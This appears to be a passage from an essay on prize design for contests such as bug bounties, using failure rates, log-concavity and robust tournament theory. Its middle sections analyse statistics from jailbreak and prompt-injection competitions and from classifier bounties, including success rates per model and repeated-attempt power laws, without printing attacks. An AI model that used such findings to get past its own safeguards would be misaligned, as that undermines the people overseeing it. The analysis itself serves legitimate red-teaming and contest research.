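With e = 1, the probability that the search lasts longer than t is the average of exp(−Lt) over all values of L, which is 1/(1 + t). The failure rate of the discovery times is also 1/(1 + t). It falls over time, as in the earlier mixture of two exponential distributions, because the people still searching are increasingly the slow ones. An organiser who plotted these times would see a heavy tail and a clearly decreasing failure rate (DFR).

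On the log scale,

−log T = log e + log L − log E.

The ratio L/E exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x), so log L − log E exceeds z with probability 1/(1 + exp(z)), which is the logistic distribution. Its failure rate, exp(z)/(1 + exp(z)), rises from 0 to 1, so winner-take-all is still best.

The table gives the incentive per unit of budget for ten participants. If each unit of effort costs the same, the two race columns also show each participant's spending on effort as a share of the budget.

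| Equal prizes for the top r | Pareto luck multiplies effort | Race, no luck in speed | Race, exponential luck in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.009 |

If an organiser with 10,000 dollars chose nine equal prizes because the discovery times in the last column have a falling failure rate, each participant would spend 91 dollars instead of 818. Small departures from the best prize schedule reduce effort much less. When luck doesn't affect speed, three equal prizes produce about an eighth less effort than a single prize.

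The mistake is partly one of direction. Good luck in a race means a short time, so the long tail of discovery times contains the people who finish last. Competition for first prize depends on the short end. If f(t) is the density of the times and F(t) the probability of finishing by t, the failure rate of the times is f(t)/(1 − F(t)), which divides by the probability of still searching. The failure rate that matters for prizes is

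t × f(t)/F(t),

which divides by the probability of having already finished. In this example both happen to equal 1/(1 + t). But luck improves as t gets shorter, so a quantity that falls with time rises with luck.

Winner-take-all would also be best if effort shortened the search by a fixed number of days instead of speeding it up in proportion. The relevant rate is then f(t)/F(t). *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) shows that this ratio falls with t whenever the density f(t) does, and the density falls here.

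### Log-concavity

The logistic result is one case of a wider pattern that depends on log-concavity, the condition mentioned earlier that guarantees a rising failure rate. A density is log-concave if the graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. For normal noise, the logarithm is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the average, a downward-opening parabola. For exponential noise, it is a straight line, the borderline case. For Pareto noise, it is −2 log x, which bends upwards, so Pareto noise is not log-concave. *Recent progress in log-concave density estimation* (2017) suggests a convenient picture of log-concave densities as having one peak and tails that shrink exponentially.

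Conversely, a rising failure rate does not guarantee log-concavity. Bagnoli and Bergstrom's counterexample is the mirror image of a Pareto distribution. Log-concavity is the more useful property here because the sum of two independent luck terms is log-concave if each term is, as *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) sets out.

The density of the total at s is the sum of f(x) × g(s − x) over all ways of dividing s into x and s − x. The logarithm of each product is log f(x) + log g(s − x). Neither term ever bends upwards, so their sum doesn't either, and the products form a log-concave surface over x and s. The mathematician András Prékopa proved that adding up such a surface over x leaves a log-concave curve in s, so the density of the total is log-concave.

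In a race, −log E has a Gumbel distribution, whose density is log-concave. If the density of log L is log-concave too, the sum of the two terms has a rising failure rate and a single prize is best. This condition holds when luck in speed is exponential, lognormal (so its logarithm is normal) or even Pareto (so its logarithm is exponential).

*Log-concave Probability Distributions* (An, 1995) proves that mixing log-convex densities, whose logarithms never bend downwards, gives another log-convex density, while mixing log-concave densities can destroy log-concavity. Differences in speed make the distribution of discovery times a mixture of exponentials, so its failure rate falls. When we take the logarithm of the discovery time, the same differences become a term in a sum, and the failure rate of the log time rises as long as log L has a log-concave density.

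Sharing the prize money can give a stronger incentive than a single prize when a few participants gain a decisive advantage. Suppose each participant has a one-in-ten chance of finding a technique so fast that everyone who has it finishes ahead of everyone who does not. The distribution of luck on the log scale then has two separate peaks. With ten participants who choose their effort before they know whether they will find the technique, four equal prizes give an incentive of 0.056, compared with 0.046 for a single prize. Sharing is better here because someone with the technique will often put first place out of reach of the rest. Moderate differences in speed do not overturn the case for a single prize.

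### Deciding when to give up

In a bounty without a deadline, participants also decide how long to keep looking. Suppose one person searches without rivals, their time costs 200 dollars a day, and the organiser pays R dollars for a valid finding. After t days without success, another day costs 200 dollars and brings in about R × h(t) dollars on average, where h is now the failure rate of the discovery time itself.

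Let this failure rate be 1/(1 + t) per day, as in the race with luck in speed. The searcher doesn't know how hard the target is, and each day without a finding suggests that it is harder than it looked. It pays to continue until R/(1 + t) has fallen to 200, so the searcher gives up at

t = R/200 − 1.

The probability of a finding by then is 1 − 1/(1 + t), or 1 − 200/R. Raising the reward from 1,000 to 5,000 dollars extends the maximum search from 4 days to 24, but raises the chance of a finding only from 80 to 96 per cent, because later days are less productive.

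An organiser with 5,000 dollars and several separate targets should therefore spread the money. One reward of 5,000 dollars yields 0.96 findings on average, while five rewards of 1,000 dollars, each for a different target, yield four. If the organiser must set aside every reward in full, the best amount is about 400 dollars, which pays for 12 or 13 targets and yields about six findings. Nobody searches for a reward of 200 dollars or less.

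Other tasks require groundwork, such as learning how a program is built or writing tools to test it, and success becomes more likely after that. Suppose the failure rate, meaning the rate at which a search that has found nothing so far succeeds, is t/100 per day after t days. It is then zero at first, 5 per cent a day after five days and 20 per cent after twenty. The probability of finding nothing by day t is exp(−t²/200), and the average search takes about 12.5 days and costs about 2,507 dollars.

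Bagnoli and Bergstrom show that when the failure rate rises, the expected remaining time falls. So if the search is worth starting, a person has even more reason to continue later and never gives up; otherwise, they do no work.

| Reward in dollars | Success when the failure rate is 1/(1 + t) | Success when the failure rate is t/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 100% |
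| 10,000 | 98% | 100% |

With this second kind of task, five rewards of 1,000 dollars achieve nothing, and two of 2,500 dollars are slightly too small, so the organiser should put the whole 5,000 dollars on one target.

As in the theorem, a falling failure rate favours spreading the money and a rising one favours concentrating it, but for a different reason. Here the organiser divides money among a lone searcher's tasks, and the failure rate determines what another day of searching is worth, whereas in the tournament the money is divided among ranks and the rate determines how often a little more effort moves someone past a rival.

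If discovery times exceed t with probability 1/(1 + t), a single prize is best in the race and many small rewards are best in the solo search. An organiser could combine the two by offering 1,000 dollars for each of five targets and paying each reward to the first person who succeeds. Neither calculation proves that this design is best when rivals can also give up, because a rival's success would then change how long it is worth searching.

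### How to tell which case applies

The rules of the competition often determine which model fits. If participants submit their best attempt or race to be first, the lottery model is a reasonable starting point. If they collect points for many findings, the organiser has to know whether an extra hour is worth the same to everyone or more to those who chose a target with more to find. If the programme has no deadline and few people work on each target, the decision to give up is likely to matter most.

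Records of hours worked can help show whether effort adds to luck or multiplies it. Suppose some participants work for 10 hours and others for 20. If effort adds to luck, the 20-hour group's scores are higher by about the same amount at the top and at the bottom, with the same spread. If effort multiplies luck, that group's scores are about twice as high throughout and twice as spread out, but the spread of their logarithms is unchanged. In a race where speed is proportional to effort, the group's discovery times are about half as long throughout. The comparison is most reliable if the organiser assigns the hours at random, since people who are already doing well may choose to stay longer.

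Examining the failure rate is useful only after this step, and on the scale where effort adds: raw scores in the first case, log scores in the second and minus the log of the time in a race. An proposes tests based on the gaps between neighbouring results. The organiser takes participants who put in similar effort, sorts their results from worst to best and multiplies each gap by the number of people above it. For exponential luck, these products are equal on average. If they tend to shrink towards the top, the failure rate is rising, and if they tend to grow, it is falling. For ten draws of Pareto luck, the average product grows from 1.25 between the bottom two to 10 between third and second place. A contest with ten participants provides only nine gaps, so the organiser would need to combine several contests to see a pattern.

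A more direct method is to run similar contests with different prize schedules and compare the effort. Drugov and Ryvkin inferred from the sales contests that the noise had a heavy tail, but their inference assumes that effort adds to luck. Under Giebe and Gürtler's more general model, a stronger response to shared prizes could also mean that effort replaces less luck for luckier people. The organiser can choose between the schedules without knowing which explanation is right, as long as the next contest resembles the ones in the trial.

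## What the data show about luck in finding flaws

The theorem depends on the luck that separates equally able participants who have worked equally hard. Organisers never see this luck directly. They can measure how many flaws each person reported, when the reports came in, or what share of attempts succeeded, but all of these mix luck with skill, effort and the difficulty of the target.

### Findings per person in bug bounties

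For software, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues collected the amounts and dates of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations (*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, 2018). Their data go up to early 2016.

Most participants found little, and a few found a great deal. For large x, the probability that a participant earned more than x bounties in one programme fell in proportion to x^(−1.63), which is a heavy tail. The paper gives two figures for where the tail breaks off, about 40 bounties and about 400. If the law held over the whole range, the most productive tenth of participants would earn about 41 per cent of the bounties. These totals depend on how good people were and how long they stayed as well as on luck, and Maillart and colleagues had no data on the time people spent.

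Maillart and colleagues also examined whether it pays to keep looking. Within one programme, the frequency of a k-th finding by the same person fell as k^(−1.85), while that person's cumulative reward rose as k^1.40. The product, which they treat as the expected payoff, shrinks as k^(−0.45), so at the tenth finding it is about 35 per cent of what it was at the first. They compare this with the St Petersburg lottery, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and the pot doubles with every head. Each round of the lottery adds the same amount to the expected winnings because the chance of reaching it halves as the pot doubles, whereas within a single bounty programme the chance falls faster than the reward grows. Over all 35 programmes together, however, the frequency fell only as k^(−1.05) and the cumulative reward rose as k^1.24, so the expected payoff grew slightly. These figures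 leave out the effort of searching, but they suggest that people do better by spreading their work over several programmes.

Participants seem to move between programmes. In a regression on 1,212 monthly observations, each new programme launched in a month was associated with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports at an existing one, depending on the specification. The drop was smaller for older programmes. Reports also decline after a launch. After running ten times as long, the typical programme received about 40 per cent as many per week, although Twitter's rate hardly changed and that of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch. The decline happens partly because people leave, so it does not measure the chance that someone who stays will find a flaw.

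Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, because their skills and habits of mind suit only some flaws. The spread of totals is weak evidence for that, because the share of participants who reach each total can fall steeply without anybody running out of flaws they can find. If the tail law held from the first bounty onwards, 32 per cent of people with more than one bounty would go on to exceed two, and 86 per cent of those with more than ten would go on to exceed eleven. The chance of another finding would rise with the number already found, presumably because people with ten findings are mostly skilled or persistent.

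The idea that testers expose different flaws because each uses a program differently goes back to work on software reliability by Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball. They compared testing with natural selection and argued that testing removes no more flaws than necessary for a program to pass its tests. By 1989, engineers had already noticed that the frequency of failures falls in inverse proportion to testing time, so a routine meant to fail only once in a billion runs needs about a billion test runs.

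### Pooling people and targets

Slow declines like these can arise even if each person's chance of success never changes. Suppose 100 people each search a separate program and stop when they find a flaw. Fifty have a 20 per cent chance of success each day, and the other fifty have a 2 per cent chance.

| Day | Fast searchers left | Slow searchers left | Chance of success that day, everyone pooled |
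|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 11.0% |
| 6 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 6.8% |
| 11 | 5.4 | 40.9 | 4.1% |
| 21 | 0.6 | 33.4 | 2.3% |

In a plot of the pooled discovery times, the failure rate (the daily chance that someone still searching finds a flaw) would fall by almost four fifths in three weeks. Each searcher's own chance would stay the same, at 20 per cent a day for a fast searcher and 2 per cent for a slow one. The pooled rate would fall only because fast searchers tend to finish first, leaving a larger share of slow ones, as in the earlier race with luck in speed.

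Participants who know their own rate of finding flaws have no reason to become more pessimistic after a bad fortnight, but those who don't know it should, because after ten days without success the probability that they are fast searchers has dropped from 50 to 12 per cent. For them, the falling rate fairly describes their prospects, as in the earlier example of deciding when to give up. Discovery times alone cannot show whether participants know their own rates.

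Pooled flaws behave like pooled people. Suppose a program has many flaws, each with a constant chance per test of causing a failure, and as many flaws have chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on. After t tests, the testers have found nearly all the flaws with chances far above 1/t, while those with chances far below 1/t rarely cause failures. The remaining failures come mainly from flaws with chances near 1/t, so their frequency falls in proportion to 1/t. This is the engineers' old rule, and it holds even if no individual flaw becomes harder to find.

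### Power laws over repeated attempts

AI models allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can repeat the same kind of attempt thousands of times. In 2024, one group working on mathematics problems and another working on jailbreaks found the same pattern. If S is the average success rate over a set of tasks after k attempts at each, then

−log S ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants. Once S is close to 1, −log S is nearly the share of tasks still unsolved, so the unsolved share shrinks as a power of k.

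Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that the power law should be surprising. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and therefore faster than any power of k. When they reexamined the data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 forbidden requests, they found that each task followed the exponential curve, while the average over tasks followed the power law.

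The power law comes from pooling tasks of different difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p across tasks is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, which means that enough tasks are extremely hard. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). The chance of solving a task on which every earlier attempt has failed is then 50 per cent at the first attempt, 9 per cent at the tenth and 1 per cent at the hundredth, although p never changes for any task. An exception, Llama 3 8B, supports this account. Attacks on this model succeeded for every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

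In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) has since disputed the power law. In tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose with the number of attempts, as it would if difficulty were log-normal across requests. A model fitted to at most 100 varied attempts per request predicted the results for 10,000 attempts. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli thinks this may only reflect the limited number of requests in the test sets, because the hardest request eventually dominates.

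Biroli's fits also separate the difficulty of a request from the luck of a single attempt. A request one standard deviation harder than average needed about 1.4 times as many attempts on the model where difficulty varied least, and 6.6 times as many on the model where it varied most.

The dispute matters for predicting how well a model withstands a very large number of attempts, but matters little for prizes, because both sides describe differences between targets rather than differences in luck between equally able participants. Even if an organiser assigned targets at random, so that getting a hard one was bad luck, a single prize would still draw out the most effort. The earlier argument about races would apply because the log-normal and the usual distributions behind the power law are all log-concave on the log scale.

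### Attempts and successes in red-teaming competitions

Competition participants differ from one another more than repeated runs of a program do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 participants in the 2025 agent red-teaming challenge made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded. Participants averaged roughly 900 attempts and 31 successes each.

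Activity and success were very uneven in the later prompt-injection competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that the top 50 of 464 users accounted for about 88 per cent of the chats and about the same share of the successes. If the same 50 people led both counts, they averaged about 4,780 chats and 152 successes each, while everyone else averaged 79 chats and 2.5 successes. Both groups would then have succeeded in 3.2 per cent of their chats. On that reading, some users had far more successes because they made far more attempts, and luck had little to do with it. The calculation is only suggestive, because the two lists of 50 may differ and the heavy users may have chosen harder targets.

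The targets differed in success rate per chat, from 0.5 per cent for attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers shuffled the order of the anonymous models for each participant, so the default model was effectively random, but participants could switch.

Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts over the whole competition. This doesn't show that the chance of discovering something new was constant, because participants could reuse a working technique in other scenarios and each use counted as a success. In a sample of the successful attacks, one group of 63 near-identical attacks, all written by one person, covered 21 scenarios and 9 models. One discovery can make many later attempts more likely to succeed, so luck seems to multiply the results of effort rather than add to them. For several models, successes also began to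 grow faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had just found a technique that worked.

When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. This test comes close to isolating luck. The attack and the target were the same in both runs, so only randomness in the model's response or its simulated surroundings can explain the difference. Over thousands of attempts, however, such luck largely averages out.

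### Hours of work and rare successes

Figures for hours worked are harder to find than figures for attempts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the hours spent on a bounty for an early version of the filters that guard Anthropic's models. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. They used usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports, to estimate 4,720 hours of work (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant.

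The participants submitted 113 reports, each on an attempt to get answers to the same ten forbidden questions. Nine reports had answers to more than six questions at half the detail an unguarded model would give, and no report had such answers to all ten. At full detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

These scores provide little evidence about whether luck has a heavy tail, because they are capped at ten. Participants also earned their money once their answers had half the detail, so they had no reason to go further. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with four reports answering the hardest and more than 30 answering the easiest. Some of the best results exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filters.

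Jailbreaks got past later versions of the filters even less often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a high-risk jailbreak as one that answered more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per thousand queries | Hours reported by finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 27, average of the four that answered all eight questions |
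| Single filter reading whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100, for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 33, average |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 30 |

The last column gives the time taken by people who succeeded, and leaves out everyone who gave up or was still searching at the end. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made one discovery. If every hour was equally likely to produce a discovery, the best estimate is one discovery per 1,736 hours of work, rather than the one per 30 hours that the column might suggest.

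Even the rates are uncertain. If discoveries are independent, one discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. That range includes the previous generation's rate. Twenty-one discoveries spread over four systems are too few to show whether the failure rate rises or falls.

### Skill is not noise

The noise in the theorem is the variation in scores that remains when ability and effort are equal. If Ada beats Bruno in nearly every contest although they work the same hours, the gap between them is mostly skill. An organiser can separate stable differences from luck by comparing the scores of people who put in the same hours in two contests. If the correlation is 0.8, about 80 per cent of the variance comes from stable differences between people and 20 per cent from luck.

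Confusing skill with luck can reverse the advice about prizes. Suppose skill follows a Pareto distribution and luck a normal one. The leaderboard will have a heavy tail, and an organiser who attributes that tail to luck will share the money widely. But normally distributed luck has an increasing failure rate (IFR), so a single prize would be best if the contestants were equally skilled. The theorem does not cover contests among people of very unequal skill.

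Skill and tools made a visible difference in the tests of the two-stage filter. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in full detail, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions that experts working outside the bounty did so with considerable effort and automated tools.

AI agents that hunt for flaws make the distinction easier to study because the experimenter can fix both the model and the budget. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compared several models, allowing each to generate the same amount of text on each of 12 targets. Sol found 116 distinct bugs, Opus 56 and Grok 25, and Sol cost about as much to run as Grok. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to luck.

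Differences between runs of the same agent can be small. In *AgentLens* (2026), an agent searched one program five times and found seven flaws in four runs and eight in the other. But every run used the same map of the program to guide the search, which removed the luck of choosing where to look. Luck plays a larger part when the outcome is a single success or failure. *MobileCybench* (2026) ran every combination of agent and task twice, and sometimes only one run succeeded. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), no agent found all the known flaws in one run, and three independent runs together found substantially more than a single run.

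In tests of agents, too, a declining total reveals little about any one search. In the Windows tests, Grok found 18, 6 and 1 new bugs in successive thirds of the budget, while Sol found 51, 22 and 43 on the same targets. Grok's decline therefore cannot mean that the targets had run out of bugs. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave agents more time and money on ten tasks. Seven remained unsolved, and five of the eight successes on the other three came within the original limits of 20 minutes and 5 dollars. Extra effort seems to bring less and less when results are pooled over tasks, but a mix of easy and impossible tasks would produce the same pattern.

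### What an organiser would have to record

The earlier test based on gaps between neighbouring results requires participants of similar ability as well as similar effort. Most competitions could collect the necessary data:

- hours, queries and computing costs for everyone, including those who find nothing
- the date on which each person stopped, so that people who gave up are not mistaken for people who never looked
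- an identifier that follows each participant from one contest to the next, to separate skill from luck
- a score for partial progress, because participants who all tie at zero leave no gaps to measure.

The organiser should also assign targets at random and give everyone the same hours.

If luck is exponentially distributed, the gap at any given rank varies from contest to contest by as much as its own average. Estimating that average to within about 10 per cent therefore takes around 100 comparable contests.

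None of the studies described here measured these gaps, and there seems to be no estimate of them for any bug bounty or red-teaming competition. The bounty records don't include hours worked, the competition totals combine people who put in very different amounts of effort, and the classifier bounties produced too few successes to estimate the gaps.

With AI agents, the experiment would be fairly cheap. A thousand runs of one agent on one target with a fixed budget, divided into groups of ten, would give 100 contests among exactly equal participants. Security researchers seldom repeat runs on that scale. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) criticises benchmarks for typically reporting a single run or an average, and calls for repeated runs and statistics on the whole distribution. The experiment would show how that agent's results vary by chance, though, and chance may affect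 results differently when people choose for themselves where to look.

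## Prizes when the shape of the noise is unknown

Few organisers can run the hundred or so comparable contests needed to measure how luck is distributed. In *Robust Tournaments* (latest version November 2026), Drugov and Ryvkin look for the best prizes when participants know the shape of the noise but the organiser knows only a limit on how widely luck can spread the results. The organiser chooses the prize schedule with the highest guarantee, which is the lowest effort a schedule could produce under any noise within that limit.

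### Why the organiser needs some limit

The limit applies to the entropy of the noise, which is the average of −log f(x) over draws x from the noise density f. Entropy is high when the noise is spread thinly over a wide range. It is 0 for uniform noise on [0,1], 1 for exponential noise with λ = 1, and 2 for the Pareto noise used earlier.

Without a limit on the size of the noise, no prize schedule could guarantee any effort. Doubling the noise for every participant doubles the distances between them, which halves the failure rate and therefore the incentive under any prize schedule. Repeated doubling would reduce effort to almost nothing.

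Variance can rank two kinds of noise in the wrong order. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compare two distributions on the interval from −1 to 1. One has density 1 − |x|, so most luck is near zero, and the other has density |x|, so most luck is near the extremes. The second has three times the variance, yet a single prize produces the same effort under both with two or three participants, and more effort under the second with four or more. Effort depends on how closely participants bunch together rather than on how far they are from the average. The two distributions have the same entropy because they contain the same densities in different places.

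### Equal weight at every position

The argument is simplest for a very large contest, in which a participant's score determines almost exactly what fraction z of the others they beat. Let w(z) be the prize at position z, with the average prize set to 1. Everyone above z, a fraction 1 − z of the field, collects any increase in the prize at z. The share of the budget that the organiser spends on rewarding people for passing position z is therefore

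γ(z) = (1 − z) × w′(z),

where w′(z) is the slope of the prize schedule. These weights average 1 over the whole ranking. As in the smaller contests, a unit of budget spent at z buys an incentive equal to the failure rate there, h(z), so the total incentive is the average of h(z) × γ(z) over all positions.

The entropy limit restricts the failure rate, h(z). The density of luck at position z is (1 − z) × h(z), and the average of −log(1 − z) is 1, so entropy equals 1 minus the average of log h(z). If the organiser knows that entropy is at most H, the average of log h(z) must be at least 1 − H. The failure rate can then be low in one part of the ranking only if it is high in another. For example, halving it over a tenth of the positions means doubling it over another tenth.

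An opponent who sees the prizes and then chooses the noise within this limit would lower the failure rate of the noise wherever the organiser has concentrated the weight. Suppose γ is 1.5 in the top half of the ranking and 0.5 in the bottom half. The most damaging response is a failure rate inversely proportional to γ, which is 0.58 times the constant rate of the same entropy in the top half and 1.73 times that rate in the bottom half. This reduces the incentive to 87 per cent of its level under the constant rate. With weights of 1.9 and 0.1, the incentive drops to 44 per cent. In general, the guarantee is proportional to the geometric mean of the weights. It approaches zero as the organiser moves all the weight to a single cut-off, which is the allocation given by the theorem for known noise.

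The geometric mean of weights that average 1 is highest when they are all equal. With γ(z) = 1 everywhere, the opponent gains nothing by shifting the noise around and can do no better than keep the failure rate constant. The worst noise is therefore exponential, with rate exp(1 − H). Equal weight means that w′(z) = 1/(1 − z), so the best prize schedule is

w(z) = −log(1 − z).

The value of H affects how much effort the organiser can count on, but not the prize schedule. An organiser who believes that some limit exists can therefore use these prizes without knowing what it is, which is unusual. In the model in *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026), the rule that maximises effort depends on the amount of noise. When there is little noise, the organiser should draw lots among everyone above a threshold, and when there is more, the organiser should give the prizes to the best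 performers.

The logarithmic schedule is also best in large contests if the organiser has a limit on average luck, measured from its lowest possible value, instead of a limit on entropy. Drugov and Ryvkin take this alternative from Carroll and Meng (2016). *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise* studies the pay of a single worker, starting from the idea that pay proportional to output is reliable because it gives the same incentive at every level of output. Under exponential noise, the logarithmic schedule also pays the same amount for each extra point of performance.

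### The logarithmic schedule in numbers

Equal weight still produces unequal prizes, because an increase in the prize near the top goes to few people and the same money therefore pays for a much larger step. A participant's prize grows by 0.69 of an average prize each time the fraction of people ahead halves, whether the participant moves from the top 20 to the top 10 per cent or from the top 2 to the top 1 per cent.

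The best fraction p of participants receives p × (1 − log p) of the budget.

| Group | Share of the budget | Lowest prize in the group, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 5.6% | 4.6 |
| Top 10% | 33% | 2.3 |
| Top 50% | 85% | 0.7 |

The Gini coefficient is 1/2, on a scale where 0 means everybody receives the same amount and a value close to 1 means one person in a large group takes everything. For comparison, Drugov and Ryvkin cite Gini coefficients for disposable income of 0.23 in Slovakia and 0.63 in South Africa.

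For a contest with a definite number of participants, n, they suggest a rule of thumb based on the earlier view of a prize schedule as several contests run at once. The organiser divides the budget into n − 1 equal parts. The first part goes to the winner alone, the top two split the second, the top three split the third, and so on down to the part that everyone except the last-placed participant shares. Rank r then receives

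(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)) / (n − 1)

of the budget. With 100 participants and 100,000 dollars, first place earns 5,230 dollars, second 4,220, tenth 2,372 and fiftieth 705. The 99th receives about 10 dollars and the last nothing.

### Few participants

In a small contest, the organiser cannot spread the weight perfectly evenly. The runner-up's luck might be ordinary in one contest and exceptional in the next. The gap between first and second prize therefore rewards effort over a wide range of positions, and the ranges for neighbouring gaps overlap. Drugov and Ryvkin calculate the prizes that come closest to an even spread.

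| Participants | Prizes from first place to last, in per cent of the budget |
|---|---|
| 3 | 90.6, 9.4, 0 |
| 4 | 79.8, 10.1, 10.1, 0 |
| 5 | 69.3, 12.7, 12.7, 5.2, 0 |
| 10 | 43.4, 12.4, 12.4, 12.4, 6.9, 4.6, 4.6, 2.1, 1.1, 0 |

They prove that, for any number of participants, first prize is larger than second and every rank but the last receives something. At the very top of the luck distribution, a participant rarely has more than one person left to overtake, so only a gap between first and second prize gives much incentive there. At the very bottom, only a gap between the last two places does. In between, the incentives from different gaps overlap, so the organiser can leave some gaps out, which is why second, third and fourth place earn the same in a contest of ten.

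With three participants, these prizes are close to winner-take-all. The rule of thumb is less accurate in small contests. With ten participants, it gives 31 per cent to first place and 20 per cent to second.

### How much a single prize can lose

Drugov and Ryvkin find that, if effort costs are quadratic, the guarantee of a single prize is lower than that of their schedule by up to 7.2 per cent with three participants, 35.5 per cent with four and 98.9 per cent with ten.

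The last figure assumes very unfavourable luck. The paper's formula for the worst noise implies that, with ten participants and one prize, each person's luck is a fixed maximum multiplied by the ninth power of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Half of all draws are then below 0.2 per cent of the maximum, while the luckiest of the ten averages 53 per cent and the second luckiest 26 per cent. Almost everybody is bunched at the bottom, where there is no prize to compete for, and the leaders are far apart. Real losses would be smaller than the bound, because the bound allows the density at the bottom to grow without limit, in which case an equilibrium might not exist.

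The bound also compares each schedule under its own worst noise, so it doesn't show what would happen if an organiser switched schedules in a particular contest. The next table shows the effect of switching for ten participants under four known distributions, calculated from the prizes above and the earlier formula for incentives. Gumbel noise arises in a race to be first. All four distributions have an entropy of at most 2, and the last column gives a lower bound for any noise within that limit.

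| Schedule | Uniform | Gumbel | Exponential | Pareto | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prize | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.0004 |
| Five equal prizes | 0.200 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| Nine equal prizes | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.00005 |
| Drugov and Ryvkin's schedule | 0.434 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

Nine equal prizes have an even lower guarantee than winner-take-all, since they too depend on near ties at a single point in the ranking. Paying everyone but the last the same amount is therefore not a safe choice for an organiser who fears heavy tails.

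Protecting against the worst case sacrifices a lot of effort when the noise is more favourable. With quadratic costs, Drugov and Ryvkin's schedule produces 57 per cent less effort than a single prize under uniform noise and 28 per cent less under Gumbel noise. Under Pareto noise, it produces almost three times as much effort as a single prize, but 45 per cent less than nine equal prizes.

### Whether to plan for the worst case

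Uncertainty about the noise does not by itself justify so many levels of prizes. Suppose the organiser thinks Gumbel and Pareto noise are equally likely and wants the highest average effort. With quadratic costs, average effort is a weighted sum of the prize gaps, so a single gap is best, as it is when the noise is known. The best schedule here is six equal prizes, which give an average incentive of 0.060, compared with 0.057 for Drugov and Ryvkin's schedule and 0.054 for a single prize. The graded prizes are best only for an organiser who cannot assign such probabilities or who mainly wants to avoid a very bad result.

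Planning for the worst case makes more sense for a platform that uses the same rules for many contests than for a laboratory designing just one. In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, a survey of auctions and similar problems, Brooks and Du (2025) argue that rules with a high worst-case guarantee tend to keep working outside the setting they were designed for.

The answer also depends on what the organiser doesn't know. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026) considers a contest in which the highest effort always wins and the organiser is unsure how steeply the cost of effort rises. Equal prizes for everyone except the last then have the highest guarantee, unless participants feel losses so strongly that the last should receive something too. An organiser who knows neither the noise nor the costs cannot simply combine the two results, because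 the result for unknown noise calls for a large first prize, while the result for unknown costs calls for a first prize no larger than the others.

### What this solves for flaw-finding

Nobody has measured the shape of the noise in a bug bounty or red-teaming competition, so a prize schedule that doesn't require knowing it is useful. The schedule also allows for some uncertainty about how effort affects the result. If effort multiplies luck, the same prizes by rank have the highest guarantee, as long as the limit applies to the logarithm of luck and an equilibrium exists.

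The theorem still relies on its other assumptions, including that participants are equally able, that their luck is independent, and that the organiser wants to maximise total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin leave participants of unequal ability to future research.

The schedule also requires a complete ranking of participants. Under the rule of thumb, a contest with 464 participants and $100,000 in prize money would pay 463 people, from $1,451 for first place down to 47 cents. Many of these prizes could go to people who found nothing.

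## Contests in which only a valid finding earns money

Few organisers would pay hundreds of people by rank when most have found nothing. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public test in which participants tried to make a guarded model answer eight forbidden questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. By the end, 339 people had passed the first question and four had passed the last.

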